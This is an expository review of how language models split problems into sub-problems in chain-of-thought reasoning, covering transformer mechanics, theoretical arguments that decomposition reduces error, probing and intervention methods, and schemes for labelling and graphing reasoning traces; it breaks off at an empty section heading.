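# Hierarchical decomposition in language-model reasoning: how it arises and whether it reflects internal structure

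## What it means for a language model to split a problem

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Given a problem with several parts, it often writes out smaller problems, solves them, and combines their answers into an answer to the whole. Researchers call this decomposition. The decomposition is hierarchical when the model also splits a sub-problem, so that the steps form a tree or a branching graph rather than just a list. Current models often do this without being told to. It is less clear how the written steps, which are part of the network's output, relate to the internal computation that produces the answer. They may track it closely, loosely or hardly at all.

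### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then go up through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a small model. Each layer makes two additions to each vector. One comes from attention, which draws in information from earlier tokens and gives more weight to the relevant ones. The other comes from a feedforward network, which works on one token's vector at a time. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, write the update for one token as

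hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Aₗ + Fₗ

where hₗ is the vector after layer l, and Aₗ and Fₗ are the contributions of attention and the feedforward network. The vector that the model holds for one token at one layer is a hidden state. Because layers add to the vector and do not replace it, a result from layer 10 can still be there for layer 20 to work on.

After the top layer, the model converts the last token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. That is one forward pass. The software appends the new token to the text and runs the network again. Two consequences matter for everything later. A single pass has a fixed number of layers, so it can only fit so many successive steps of calculation. And whatever the model writes becomes input: once "24" stands in the text, every later pass can attend to it. (Later passes can also attend to the hidden states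 at earlier tokens, so the visible words are not the only channel from one pass to the next.)

In pretraining, developers adjust the network's weights until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text, which includes textbooks, worked solutions and forum answers. After tuning the model to follow instructions, many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. In the simplest version, the reward depends only on the final answer, so the steps can take any form. A reasoning model is one that has learned, usually through reinforcement learning, to write at length before it answers.

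### The desk problem

We can define most of the vocabulary with one invented problem. A school has 3 classrooms with 8 desks each, a library with twice as many desks as one classroom, and 5 bicycles. How many desks are there?

The total depends on the number of desks in the classrooms and the number in the library. The classroom figure depends on the number of classrooms and the desks in each, which gives 3 × 8 = 24. The library figure is twice the number of desks in one classroom, or 2 × 8 = 16. The total is therefore 24 + 16 = 40. Nothing depends on the bicycles. A dependency graph shows which quantities must be worked out before which others. The graph for this problem is not quite a tree, because both branches use the 8. A solver can work out 24 and 16 in either order, as long as both come before 40.

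A model might respond in any of these ways:

| Form | Text |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 40. |
| Flat trace | 3 × 8 = 24. 2 × 8 = 16. 24 + 16 = 40. |
| Hierarchical trace | The total is the classroom desks plus the library desks. Classroom desks: 3 rooms of 8, so 24. Library desks: these depend on one classroom, which has 8, so 16. Total: 24 + 16 = 40. |

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps before a final answer, and a trace is the text of one such chain, treated as data. Both traces in the table reach the same numbers in the same order. The hierarchical trace also includes subgoals. It lists the classroom desks and the library desks as quantities to find before calculating them, and it shows that one of them depends on something lower in the hierarchy.

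The flat trace and the hierarchical one have the same dependency graph, because both compute 40 from 24 and 16. Any correct worked solution has to respect the problem's dependencies, so a tidy graph may reflect the problem more than the model. The choices that the problem leaves open are more informative, such as whether the trace announces subgoals or includes a line about the bicycles.

The categories researchers apply to traces are much older than language models. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, described a theorem-proving program whose sub-problems produced further sub-problems, in a hierarchy that grew as the program ran. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, sort steps by the mathematician George Pólya's four stages (understand, plan, carry out, look back) and place decomposition under planning.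 They treat the scheme as a working tool, not a model of cognition.

Subgoal setting and backward chaining are older ideas that are easy to confuse. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) defines subgoal setting as breaking a problem into manageable steps, and backward chaining as working from the desired outcome towards the starting point. The hierarchical trace above does some of both, since it starts from the total and works back to the quantities needed to compute it.

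### Three things called decomposition

The word covers at least three phenomena in the research literature, and they come apart even on a problem this small.

The plainest is a matter of text. The trace contains 24 and 16 before it contains 40, and anyone can check this by reading.

A model can also decompose a problem across its layers, without writing out the steps. Suppose a model immediately answers "40". Within that single forward pass, a middle layer might already represent 24 and 16, and later layers might add them. Yang and colleagues look for this pattern in tasks such as turning "fast" into "Slow", which requires finding the antonym and then capitalizing it. Their prompts include example inputs and final outputs, but not the intermediate word. If the network works in stages, "slow" should appear in the hidden states at an intermediate layer and "Slow" at a later one. But a network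 could in principle map "fast" directly to "Slow", as a lookup table would.

The third phenomenon is geometric. A hidden state is a point in a high-dimensional space, and the points for related items may form a tree-like arrangement. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) look for a projection B of the hidden states under which the distance ‖Bx − By‖ between two points matches the number of branches between the corresponding nodes of a tree. They also look for a direction along which the points line up by depth. On the desk problem, the projected points for 24 and 16 would each lie one unit from the point for 40 and two units from each other. This arrangement carries no information about what the network computed first.

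Any one of these can occur without the others. A model can write lines like "3 × 8 = 24" by recalling the multiplication table, with no staged computation inside any single pass, because the text carries the structure from one line to the next. It could also, in principle, have reached 40 before writing the first line and then written steps that lead there. In the "fast" to "Slow" case, the model computes in stages internally but writes no steps. That computation is a chain of two operations, so it has no branches for a tree-like geometry to reflect. A tree-like geometry can also exist when the model isn't solving a problem. Dawes and colleagues point to earlier work that found grammatical trees in hidden states, and the phrase "twice as many desks as one classroom" has a grammatical tree whether or not a question follows it.

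So a finding about one of the three does not carry over to the next without further evidence.

### Prompted and spontaneous splitting

Chain of thought began as a way of writing prompts. Around 2022, language models did badly on simple word problems, and researchers found that they did better when the prompt included a worked solution. In the standard example, which *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces, Roger has 5 tennis balls and gets 2 cans of 3 balls each. The solution first works out that the cans hold 6 balls, then adds the original 5 to get 11. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the technique raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 16% to 47%. Other researchers soon found that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" also helped on many problems, without task-specific examples.

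In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) first gave the model examples of problems broken into sub-problems, followed by a new problem to break up. They then posed the resulting sub-problems one at a time, including the earlier answers each time. For arithmetic, they merged these two stages. Their example prompt contains the question of how many apples Elsa and Anna have together if Elsa has 5 and Anna has 2 more than Elsa, followed by a list of two smaller questions and then the answers to each. For comparison, they used a chain-of-thought prompt with the same solution but without the list of questions.

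On a task of joining the last letters of twelve words, accuracy was 74.0% with least-to-most prompting and 31.8% with chain of thought. On SCAN, a test of translating commands into sequences of actions, accuracy was 99.7% and 16.2% respectively on the part of the benchmark where the action sequences are longer than those in the training set. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) offers a mathematical account of why splitting a problem can lower error.

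Least-to-most prompting shows that a model can follow a demonstrated way of splitting problems and extend it to longer ones. This ability is not evidence that the model has a habit of spontaneous decomposition, meaning that it splits problems without a prompt, example or program telling it to. The prompt already contained the split, and pretraining teaches a model to continue patterns. In the two-stage version, the researchers' procedure also decided what the model saw next.

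A model may be able to split a problem and still not do so. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5.2, when told to count the 1s in a string one at a time, tried to give the total directly and got it wrong, although it very probably could count them one at a time when its internal reasoning was on. On a different problem, when told only to "think step by step", the same model often found an efficient breakdown that nobody had shown it. This second case is near the border of the definition, because the instruction asked for steps but did not supply the sub-problems. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction. It calls least-to-most prompting explicit decomposition and ordinary chain of thought implicit, because in chain of thought the model chooses the size of its steps and need not name any sub-problem.

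The best direct evidence that language models write out reasoning without being asked comes from *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to stop it. The researchers asked 29 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) for only the final answer, without working. They counted a reply as long if it exceeded 16 tokens. On average, 43% of replies on GSM8K were long, with individual models ranging from 0% to 100%. Length is only a rough sign of reasoning, so they had a language model judge a sample of the replies. It found a real step towards the answer in 63% of the long GSM8K replies and in at most 1% of short replies on any benchmark. Most of the other long replies just restated the question or added similar padding.

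The length of replies depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Almost every GSM8K reply was long when the prompt didn't mention working, and a third were still long when it forbade showing any. To get a direct answer, Ariel and colleagues had to write the opening of the answer for the model and cut the reply off 16 tokens later. They also note that the flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off.

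The judge counted any calculation or deduction that the question did not state, so the result concerns spontaneous chain of thought, and a single calculation is far from a hierarchy of sub-problems. The behaviour also depends heavily on the prompt. When the prompt included five solved questions that gave only the answers, the share of long GSM8K replies fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. If five examples can nearly eliminate the steps, it is unsurprising that a few examples of another kind can elicit them, and behaviour with either set is a poor guide to behaviour without examples. "Spontaneous" describes only the prompt, since something in training presumably produced the habit.

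### What probes and interventions can establish

Newell and colleagues remark in a footnote that thinking aloud is behaviour like any other, and that what it reveals about the processes inside is a separate question. They could answer that question for their own program because they had written it and could determine exactly how its printed steps corresponded to its internal ones. Simon and Newell add in *Human Problem Solving*, a review of the theory as it stood in 1970, that a program which gives the same answers as a person explains the person's thinking only if it reaches them by the same processes. Nobody wrote the steps a language model follows. Its weights were set by training, so researchers have to study its internal processes by other means.

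A probe is a small predictor that reads a property off hidden states. To build one for the desk problem, a researcher would write thousands of variants with different numbers, record the hidden state at the final question mark, before the model has written anything, and fit a linear function from those vectors to the number of classroom desks. If the function predicts that number on new variants, the information is present at that layer in an accessible form. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates the presence of information from the ease of extracting it. The distinction matters in arithmetic because a hidden state that holds only 3 and 8 already determines 24, so a sufficiently powerful probe could do the multiplication itself. Linear probes limit that risk but can miss information that the network stores nonlinearly. A probe may also succeed by memorising which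 words go with which labels. Researchers test for this by fitting the same probe to random labels, a check that *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes. Even a clean result does not show whether the model uses the information.

An intervention tests whether a model uses the information in its hidden states by changing something and observing the output. Ablation removes part of a hidden state to test what the model would do without it, which *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes as a counterfactual. Dawes and colleagues replace the state x with (I − P)x, where P projects x onto the directions that their probes identified. This removes the component of x along those directions and leaves the rest. Removing almost anything can hurt a network, so the result needs a baseline. On GSM8K, ablating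 their tree-distance directions lowered a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy by 5.49 points, while ablating the same number of random directions lowered it by 2.75, so the relevant effect is the 2.74-point difference.

Patching copies a hidden state from one run into another. A second school with 4 classrooms, and everything else equal, has 32 + 16 = 48 desks. If copying one hidden state from that run into the original changes the answer from 40 to 48, the state carried information about the classrooms that later layers used. That information might have been the total, 32, or only the number of classrooms, 4. A third school, with 2 classrooms of 12 desks, helps distinguish the two. Its classroom total is also 24, as in the original, so if the state carries only the total, copying it over should leave the answer at 40. The written trace can be tested in the same way, by changing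 "24" to "34", letting the model continue, and checking whether it ends at 50.

Interventions also have limitations. Patching may put a network in a state it never reaches on its own, and an effect on the answer does not show what the altered state represented. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), probing and patching gave such different results that either method alone would have given the wrong picture of where transformers count objects in images. In the final layer, probes decoded the count accurately from the objects' tokens, but patching those tokens no longer changed the prediction. In the middle layers, patching changed the prediction even though probes recovered little about the count.

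These tools let us divide the puzzle about the desks into three questions that evidence can help answer. Do models split problems without being prompted to, and do they split the parts again? What in their training produces this habit? And when a model writes 24 and 16 before answering 40, did the network use those numbers to compute 40, or would it have reached the same answer without them?

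## Theory: why splitting a problem can reduce error

A model that answers the desk problem with just "40" must do two multiplications and an addition in one forward pass, which a large network can easily do. On longer problems, writing out intermediate results could help for any of three reasons. The network may have too few layers to do the calculation in one pass. The calculation may fit into one pass but be practically impossible to learn from questions and final answers alone. Even a model that has learned to answer directly might make fewer mistakes if it narrowed the answer down in stages.

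### Calculations that don't fit in one pass

Suppose five cups stand in a row, and each instruction in a long list puts them in a new order. Following the list from the top to find where the cups end up takes as many steps as there are instructions. A team of helpers can work faster by merging each pair of neighbouring instructions into one, then merging the results in pairs, and so on, so that 1,000 instructions take about ten rounds. But the number of rounds still grows with the list, whereas a transformer has the same number of layers however long its input is.

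Complexity theory makes this precise. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) recounts earlier proofs that a transformer answering immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, the problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve. The cup problem is a case of running a finite-state machine, which reads one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed set of states (here, the 120 possible orders of the cups). Running such machines in general is outside TC⁰, unless two classes that most theorists believe to be different are in fact the same.

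Written steps get around this. If the model writes down the order of the cups after each instruction, the next pass only has to apply one more instruction. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as an increase in "effective depth". Each output loops back as input, so the depth of the whole computation grows with the length of the text.

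How much a model gains depends on how much it writes. Merrill and Sabharwal's results, together with the earlier ones, look like this:

| Written steps, for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Perhaps slightly more, but Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem where it helps |
| Proportional to n | Any finite-state machine |
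| Polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The results in the last two rows come from constructing a transformer that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, carrying out one step with each token it writes. The construction needs an idealised form of attention and a small change to how transformers normalise their hidden states. The limits on what transformers can do do not depend on these assumptions. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that T written steps are enough for any problem that a Boolean circuit of size T can solve.

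Feng and colleagues study tasks closer to schoolwork, namely evaluating bracketed arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. They use whole numbers modulo a prime so that every number is a single token. Again assuming that the two complexity classes differ, they prove that a transformer with any fixed number of layers must fail to answer directly once the problem is long enough, even if its width grows polynomially with the problem's length. Yet a five-layer transformer of constant width can write out a full solution to any of the arithmetic problems by doing one operation at a time and copying the rest of the expression.

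They extend the result to dynamic programming, a family of methods that solve each sub-problem after the ones it depends on. Each sub-problem may use only a fixed number of earlier results. Of the expressivity results, this one is closest to decomposition as defined here, because the written text lists the nodes of a dependency graph, each after the nodes it depends on.

Feng and colleagues also trained small transformers on both mathematical tasks and two dynamic-programming problems. Three-layer networks trained on worked solutions were almost perfectly accurate, even on systems of five equations, where a solution is about 500 tokens long. Networks trained only on final answers mostly stayed below 60% accuracy, even with more layers.

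The theorems concern what some setting of the weights could do as problems grow without limit. They don't give the length at which a particular network will start to fail, and the desk problem is surely well short of it. They also don't require subgoals. A model that wrote out a Turing machine's steps as a long list of tiny moves would gain all the computational power in the table without splitting the problem in any way a reader would recognise.

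*Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* objects instead that the depth argument leaves out uncertainty about which task the model should do. It argues that worked examples in a prompt help mainly by showing which steps to take, so that the model can combine simpler sub-tasks it mastered in pretraining. This may well be part of why prompting works, but it explains less about spontaneous decomposition, where no example shows the steps.

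### Tasks that a network can only learn in pieces

Suppose that a network receives a string of bits and must output whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even, without being given those positions. A shallow circuit can compute the answer, so the difficulty is finding the right positions rather than a lack of depth. On random strings, a guess that includes even one wrong position does no better than chance, so training gets almost no signal about whether it is closer to the right set.

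Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) show in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* that training on intermediate answers makes this problem learnable. In their version, half of the d input bits determine the answer. They group these bits into pairs, label each pair as odd or even, then do the same for pairs of pairs, up to the whole set, so that the labels form a binary tree. During training, the network is given the correct labels in sequence and learns to predict each one from the input and the earlier labels. Each label depends on only two earlier values, so the network never has to find more than two relevant positions at once.

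With these labels, the number of training updates grows only polynomially with d. The bound on this number grows exponentially with the size of the sub-problems, measured by how many earlier values each step depends on. When the trained network runs on its own, it builds on its own sub-answers, which may be wrong. The researchers show that the error rate on the final answer is at most the sum of the error rates on the individual steps.

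The stronger, general theorem shows that a network given enough intermediate labels can efficiently learn any function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, these include functions on which no polynomial-time learner can do much better than random guessing if it sees only inputs and final answers.

The proof applies to a simple recurrent network, an older design that reads its input one symbol at a time, and not to a transformer. It also assumes that someone supplies the right sub-answers, which is reasonable for training on worked solutions. Wies and colleagues cite an experiment on eight-digit addition in which including the intermediate calculations raised accuracy from about 35% to over 99%. The assumption doesn't hold for reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer, because the model has to find useful intermediate steps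 itself.

### Narrowing down the answer in stages

Nadgir and colleagues ask how many mistakes a model makes on problems it can already learn. They treat answering a question as choosing one of m options. The model has learned from D examples, divided equally among the options. Each question is a point in a space of d dimensions, where d is the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways the questions vary.

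Their formula for the error comes from two effects of adding options.

1. Each option has D/m examples. In d dimensions, the typical distance from a new question to the nearest example with the same answer is proportional to (D/m)^(−1/d), which equals m^(1/d) D^(−1/d). With more options, the nearest useful example is further away.
2. The regions belonging to different options share the same space, so with more of them the gaps between regions shrink, at best in proportion to m^(−1/d). The model's probabilities must therefore change more steeply from place to place. If K is the steepest rate of change, K has to grow at least as fast as m^(1/d).

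The model is right at the training examples, and its probability of being right falls by at most K for each unit of distance from them. The error is therefore at most K times the distance. If K is as small as it can be, the product is

error ∝ m^(2/d) D^(−1/d)

Suppose a system has to name one square on a chessboard, and d = 4. The exponent 2/d is then ½, so the error for a choice among m options is √m, in units of a constant that is the same for every choice. Choosing among all 64 squares at once gives an error of √64 = 8. The system could instead choose the row and then the column. Each of these choices has 8 options and an error of √8, or about 2.83. The chance that at least one step goes wrong is no more than the sum of the chances for each, so the total error is at most about 5.66.

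| Way of choosing the square | Options at each step | Error |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 64 | 8 |
| Half of the board, then a square within it | 2, 32 | 7.07 |
| Row, then column | 8, 8 | 5.66 |
| A quarter of the board, a quarter of that, then the square | 4, 4, 4 | 6 |
| Six successive halvings | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8.49 |

The two-step rows show why balance matters. Both splits cover 64 squares, but the uneven one leaves a large, error-prone choice for the second step. For a fixed number of steps, the total is smallest when every step has the same number of options.

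The best number of options per step follows from a little calculus. To reach N possible answers with m options at a time takes ln N / ln m steps, so the total error is proportional to

m^(2/d) × ln N / ln m

Setting the derivative with respect to m to zero gives (2/d) ln m = 1, or m* = e^(d/2). For d = 4 this is about 7.4, so the row-and-column method, which uses m = 8, is close to optimal. The optimal number of steps is (2/d) ln N, or about 2.1 for the chessboard. Halving the board six times produces more error than not splitting the problem at all.

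The same formula applies to what Nadgir and colleagues call thinking, where the chain is longer than the problem needs and several paths lead to the same answer. They argue that the extra paths reduce the effective number of options at each step. Under the formula, the added length lowers the error if the steps were too big and raises it if they were already small. Doubling the length of the one-step method would cut the effective options per step from 64 to 8, and the error would fall. Doubling the length of the 4-4-4 chain would give six steps with effectively two options each, and the error would rise from 6 to 8.49.

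By this formula, two equal steps give a lower error than a single step only if there are more than 2^d possible answers. That threshold is 16 for d = 4 and just over a million for d = 20. The formula's penalty for very small steps is also partly an artefact. It assigns one unit of error to a step with a single option, where no mistake is possible, so it may well exaggerate the error for a step with two. The formula is also an upper bound on the error, but the researchers treat it as an equality for direct answers when they calculate how much splitting gains.

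The branches of the tree in this argument are alternatives, and a chain of thought follows a single path from the root to one leaf. In the desk example, the branches are sub-problems, and a solver needs both the 24 and the 16 to count the desks. The theory is about narrowing down an answer step by step, which a flat trace can do as well as a hierarchical one.

### Testing the formula

Nadgir and colleagues first checked the scaling law on image recognition, merging or splitting the categories of a standard dataset to vary their number, m. Error grew roughly as m^0.31 when the categories were meaningful and stayed about constant when they were random groupings. An exponent of 0.31 implies a dimension of 6.45. They describe this as close to an earlier estimate of 15 ± 5 for the same images, though it is less than half the central value.

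They then trained two-layer transformers on synthetic trees. The root of each tree is 0 or 1, depending on a random input vector, and every branch either copies that value or flips it. The network receives the vector and a leaf's name and must give that leaf's value, either directly or after writing out the value of each node on the way down. Among trees with the same number of leaves, error was lowest when every level had the same number of branches, as the theory predicts. When the researchers lengthened the paths with redundant nodes, error rose on trees with few branches per level and fell on trees with many.

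This is good evidence that the effect exists in a small network that has learned the tree from examples. The result matches the theory less closely than it appears to, because the final answer is always 0 or 1. A larger tree increases the number of leaves that could appear in a question, but not the number of possible answers. According to the theory, trees with all their branching at the first step should also be as hard as answering directly, but they often had lower error. The researchers think this is because the network writes each node as several tokens, which splits the choice further.

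For full-sized language models, the researchers wrote five prompts that elicited progressively longer solutions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, made the fewest errors at intermediate lengths on both GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of harder competition problems. The researchers also ran DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and divided the problems into four groups by the average length of the model's solutions. The group with the longest solutions, which they treated as the hardest, showed no clear optimal length, although longer reasoning could still increase the error.

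These curves are weaker evidence than the synthetic trees. In the shortest prompt, the researchers asked the model only for the important steps, and in the longest they asked it to explain every step and check it twice. The longer solutions therefore contained more checking, but may not have split the problem more finely. The researchers also chose the boundaries between the AIME groups to give the clearest signal. They acknowledge that the experiments don't definitively prove that an optimal length exists.

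### How long should the chain be?

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also derive an optimal length in *When More is Less*, but from different assumptions. They assume that a step can fail because the language model either poses the wrong sub-question or answers the right one incorrectly. Finer splitting makes each sub-question easier to answer but not easier to pose, and the language model has to pose one at every step.

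Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 50% chance of answering the whole problem incorrectly in one step, that this error rate shrinks in proportion to the number of steps, and that every step carries a 2% risk of a wrong sub-question. The accuracy after N steps is then

[0.98 × (1 − 0.5/N)]^N

This gives an accuracy of 49% with one step, about 54% with two to four, and 47% with twelve. The decline comes entirely from the fixed 2% risk that each step adds. Without it, accuracy would keep rising with the number of steps.

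In their cleanest experiment, small networks add up lists of numbers, doing a set number of additions per step. With 24 additions, accuracy was 96% for five steps, 94% for eight, 89% for twelve, and 68% for 24 steps of one addition each. In similar tests, very short chains also did worse. Because the researchers controlled the number of additions per step, this is much better evidence that splitting a problem too finely causes errors than a correlation in ordinary model output would be.

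Wu and colleagues also sampled 60 solutions of varied length to each of 30 competition problems. The best length fell from 14 steps for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 4 for the 72-billion-parameter version. Both theories are consistent with this result. In Wu and colleagues' account, a stronger model can handle larger sub-questions. Nadgir and colleagues suggest that a stronger model's hidden states capture more of the problem's relevant dimensions, which raises d and so reduces the best number of steps, (2/d) ln N.

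The two theories disagree about whether harder problems need longer chains. Wu and colleagues conclude that they do, and found a correlation of 0.57 between difficulty and best length for the smallest model. In Nadgir and colleagues' formula, the best length depends only on the number of possible answers and the dimension, so a hard problem doesn't necessarily need a long chain. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) supports the link with difficulty, because the best length in three small Qwen2.5 models increased steadily from GSM8K to the harder levels of MATH. That doesn't refute Nadgir and colleagues' formula, since the harder problems may also have more possible answers. Models do write more on hard questions, up to 2.9 times as many tokens in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), but they may not need all of those tokens.

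Many studies have found that accuracy rises with solution length and then falls. *Critical Thinking* (2025) reports this pattern for a range of models and reasoning tasks, and the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several more studies. Much of this evidence compares solutions that happened to be short or long. For example, *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) ranked ten answers to each question by length and found the highest accuracy between the shortest and the fourth shortest. But a model that has already made a mistake may keep writing, so the mistake may cause the extra length rather than result from it.

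Length also seems to matter mostly on questions that a model can sometimes solve. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), accuracy on the hardest questions was low regardless of length, which may be why the hardest AIME group showed no clear optimum. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) offers another explanation for the decline, attributing it to the limited capacity of attention rather than the difficulty of the sub-tasks. A curve of accuracy against length is not enough on its own to distinguish these explanations.

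### What the argument takes for granted

Nadgir and colleagues assume that the model can already identify the plausible next steps. Their formula therefore covers the risk of picking the wrong step, but not the risk of never considering the right one. They consider this assumption reasonable for mathematics, logic and code, and less so for creative writing. Even in mathematics, it leaves out much of what makes a problem hard. A chessboard is already divided into rows and columns, but someone facing an unfamiliar problem first has to work out how to divide it.

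Their measurements on Qwen3-32B have the same limitation. As the theory predicts, the model was much less uncertain about the next token in worked GSM8K solutions than about the answer when it had to answer immediately. But people wrote those solutions, so the results show that a good split makes each step easier to predict, but not whether the model would have found the split itself.

The formula is also hard to apply to a real task. Benchmarks don't contain every possible line of reasoning, so nobody can count the options at each step, and the intrinsic dimension is hard to estimate for a single task. The researchers suggest working backwards from the results: if longer reasoning helps, the steps were probably too large, and if it hurts, they were too small. Used this way, the theory can explain either outcome, so neither outcome tests it.

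These results don't show that training will lead a model to split problems, which depends on the training text and the rewards. They also don't imply that the network stores a tree. In the synthetic experiments, the tree was in the training examples, and at each step the network only had to predict the next node from the text so far. Nadgir and colleagues point out that the steps don't have to make sense to a human reader, as long as the predictions branch in the right way. A model could therefore get the full benefit of splitting even if the tree existed only in the text.

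## Observation: counting and mapping subgoals in written reasoning

Researchers measure decomposition in written traces by labelling each step and counting how many set a subgoal, or by mapping the connections between steps as a graph and studying it. Traces can run to hundreds of steps, so another language model, known as a judge, usually reads them.

### Labelling each step

Studies often start from the four labels that Gandhi and colleagues used in their training experiments: subgoal setting, backward chaining, verification and backtracking. Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, added four more so that every step would have a label. They had GPT-5.4 cut traces into steps and give each step one of the eight. Applied to the desk problem, the labels would work roughly like this:

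| Label | What the step does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoal setting | Names smaller targets before solving them | "The total is the classroom desks plus the library desks." |
| Backward chaining | Starts from the desired result and asks what it requires | "To get the library figure, I need the desks in one classroom." |
| Verification | Checks a result against the problem | "24 and 16 make 40, and the bicycles don't count." |
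| Backtracking | Drops a failing approach for another | "Doubling 24 is wrong, so I'll double 8." |
| Problem setup | Puts the problem into a workable form | "Let c be the desks in one classroom." |
| Forward reasoning | Draws the next conclusion (the default label) | "3 × 8 = 24." |
| Final answer | Gives the answer | "40." |
| Non-productive | Repeats something already established | "So, again, the classrooms have 24." |

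Under this scheme, the flat desk trace has two steps of forward reasoning and a final answer. A judge could label the first step of the hierarchical trace as either subgoal setting or backward chaining.

Pardinas and colleagues applied the labels to solutions that a 15-billion-parameter model wrote for the 30 AIME 2025 problems before and after reinforcement learning. The earlier version had already learned from examples of explicit reasoning, so both versions write long traces.

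| Share of steps | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoal setting | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Backward chaining | about 0% | 1.0% |
| Verification | 5.3% | 8.1% |
| Backtracking | 5.6% | 6.4% |
| Non-productive | 21.4% | 14.2% |

The remaining two-thirds or so of the steps in each version were setup, forward reasoning and final answers.

The share of steps that set subgoals is a poor guide to how much a model decomposes a problem, because one sentence can announce a split that takes the next fifty steps to carry out. In a trace of 100 steps, 1.4% is a little more than one such sentence, which may be all that the problem needs. The share also depends on how many non-productive steps the trace contains. The drop in those steps would by itself have raised subgoal setting only from 0.5% to about 0.55%, so it doesn't explain the rise to 1.4%.

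Recording whether a trace contains any subgoals (presence) is different from recording how many it contains (frequency). *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared these two kinds of record by testing how well each reveals which model wrote a trace. For the smallest and largest Qwen3 models, adding frequency improved accuracy by 3 to 14% over presence alone.

They also tested whether fixed labels miss important behaviour. Their method has a language model compare traces from two models, propose features that distinguish them, and add more features whenever the resulting classifier makes a mistake. These features separated Qwen3 models of different sizes 11.7% more accurately on average than Gandhi and colleagues' labels did. The features included circular reasoning, which was more common in the smaller models, and writing out the structure of a molecule to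 examine its bonds. On MATH-500, the fixed labels did about as well for all but the smallest models, so they may suit mathematics better than other subjects. But telling models apart is a different task from measuring decomposition, and a behaviour that all models share would not help distinguish them.

### Connecting the steps

A list of labels doesn't show which steps belong to which subgoal. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, record this by turning a trace into a graph. Each node is a sentence or part of one, with a label such as Planning, Reasoning or Conclusion. Edges run from earlier nodes to later ones and have 14 possible labels. Four matter most here:

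- *infer* connects a premise to a result.
- *execute* connects a plan to the step that carries it out.
- *decompose* connects a coarse plan to a finer one.
- *proceed* connects a plan to whatever prompted it.

One reasonable coding of the hierarchical desk trace is:

| Node | Text | Label | Incoming edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The total is the classroom desks plus the library desks. | Planning | *proceed* from the problem |
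| 2 | Classroom desks: | Planning | *decompose* from 1 |
| 3 | 3 rooms of 8, so 24. | Reasoning | *execute* from 2, *infer* from the problem |
| 4 | Library desks: | Planning | *decompose* from 1 |
| 5 | These depend on one classroom, which has 8, so 16. | Reasoning | *execute* from 4, *infer* from the problem |
| 6 | Total: 24 + 16 = 40. | Conclusion | *infer* from 3 and 5 |

Depth is the number of edges on the graph's longest path. Here that path runs from the problem through nodes 1, 2 and 3 to node 6, so the depth is 4. Branching is the number of finer plans that come from one plan, which is two for node 1. Reuse is the number of later steps that use the same result. If the trace had stated "one classroom has 8 desks" as a separate step, the steps that produce 24 and 16 would both use it, so its reuse would be 2.

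The *infer* edges alone give a depth of 2, and the flat trace has the same *infer* edges, so only the planning edges distinguish the two traces. By this measure, a decomposition is hierarchical when it has at least two *decompose* edges in a row. The desk trace does not qualify because its second split, from the library to one classroom, is inside node 5.

The coding is also fragile. If an annotator labels node 1 Reasoning instead of Planning, its edges to nodes 2 and 4 become *proceed* edges, and the graph no longer contains any decomposition. Lee and colleagues' annotators disagreed most often about whether a node counts as Reasoning or something else. One such case was a sentence that both noted a midpoint and proposed using the midpoint formula.

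### How reliable are the graphs?

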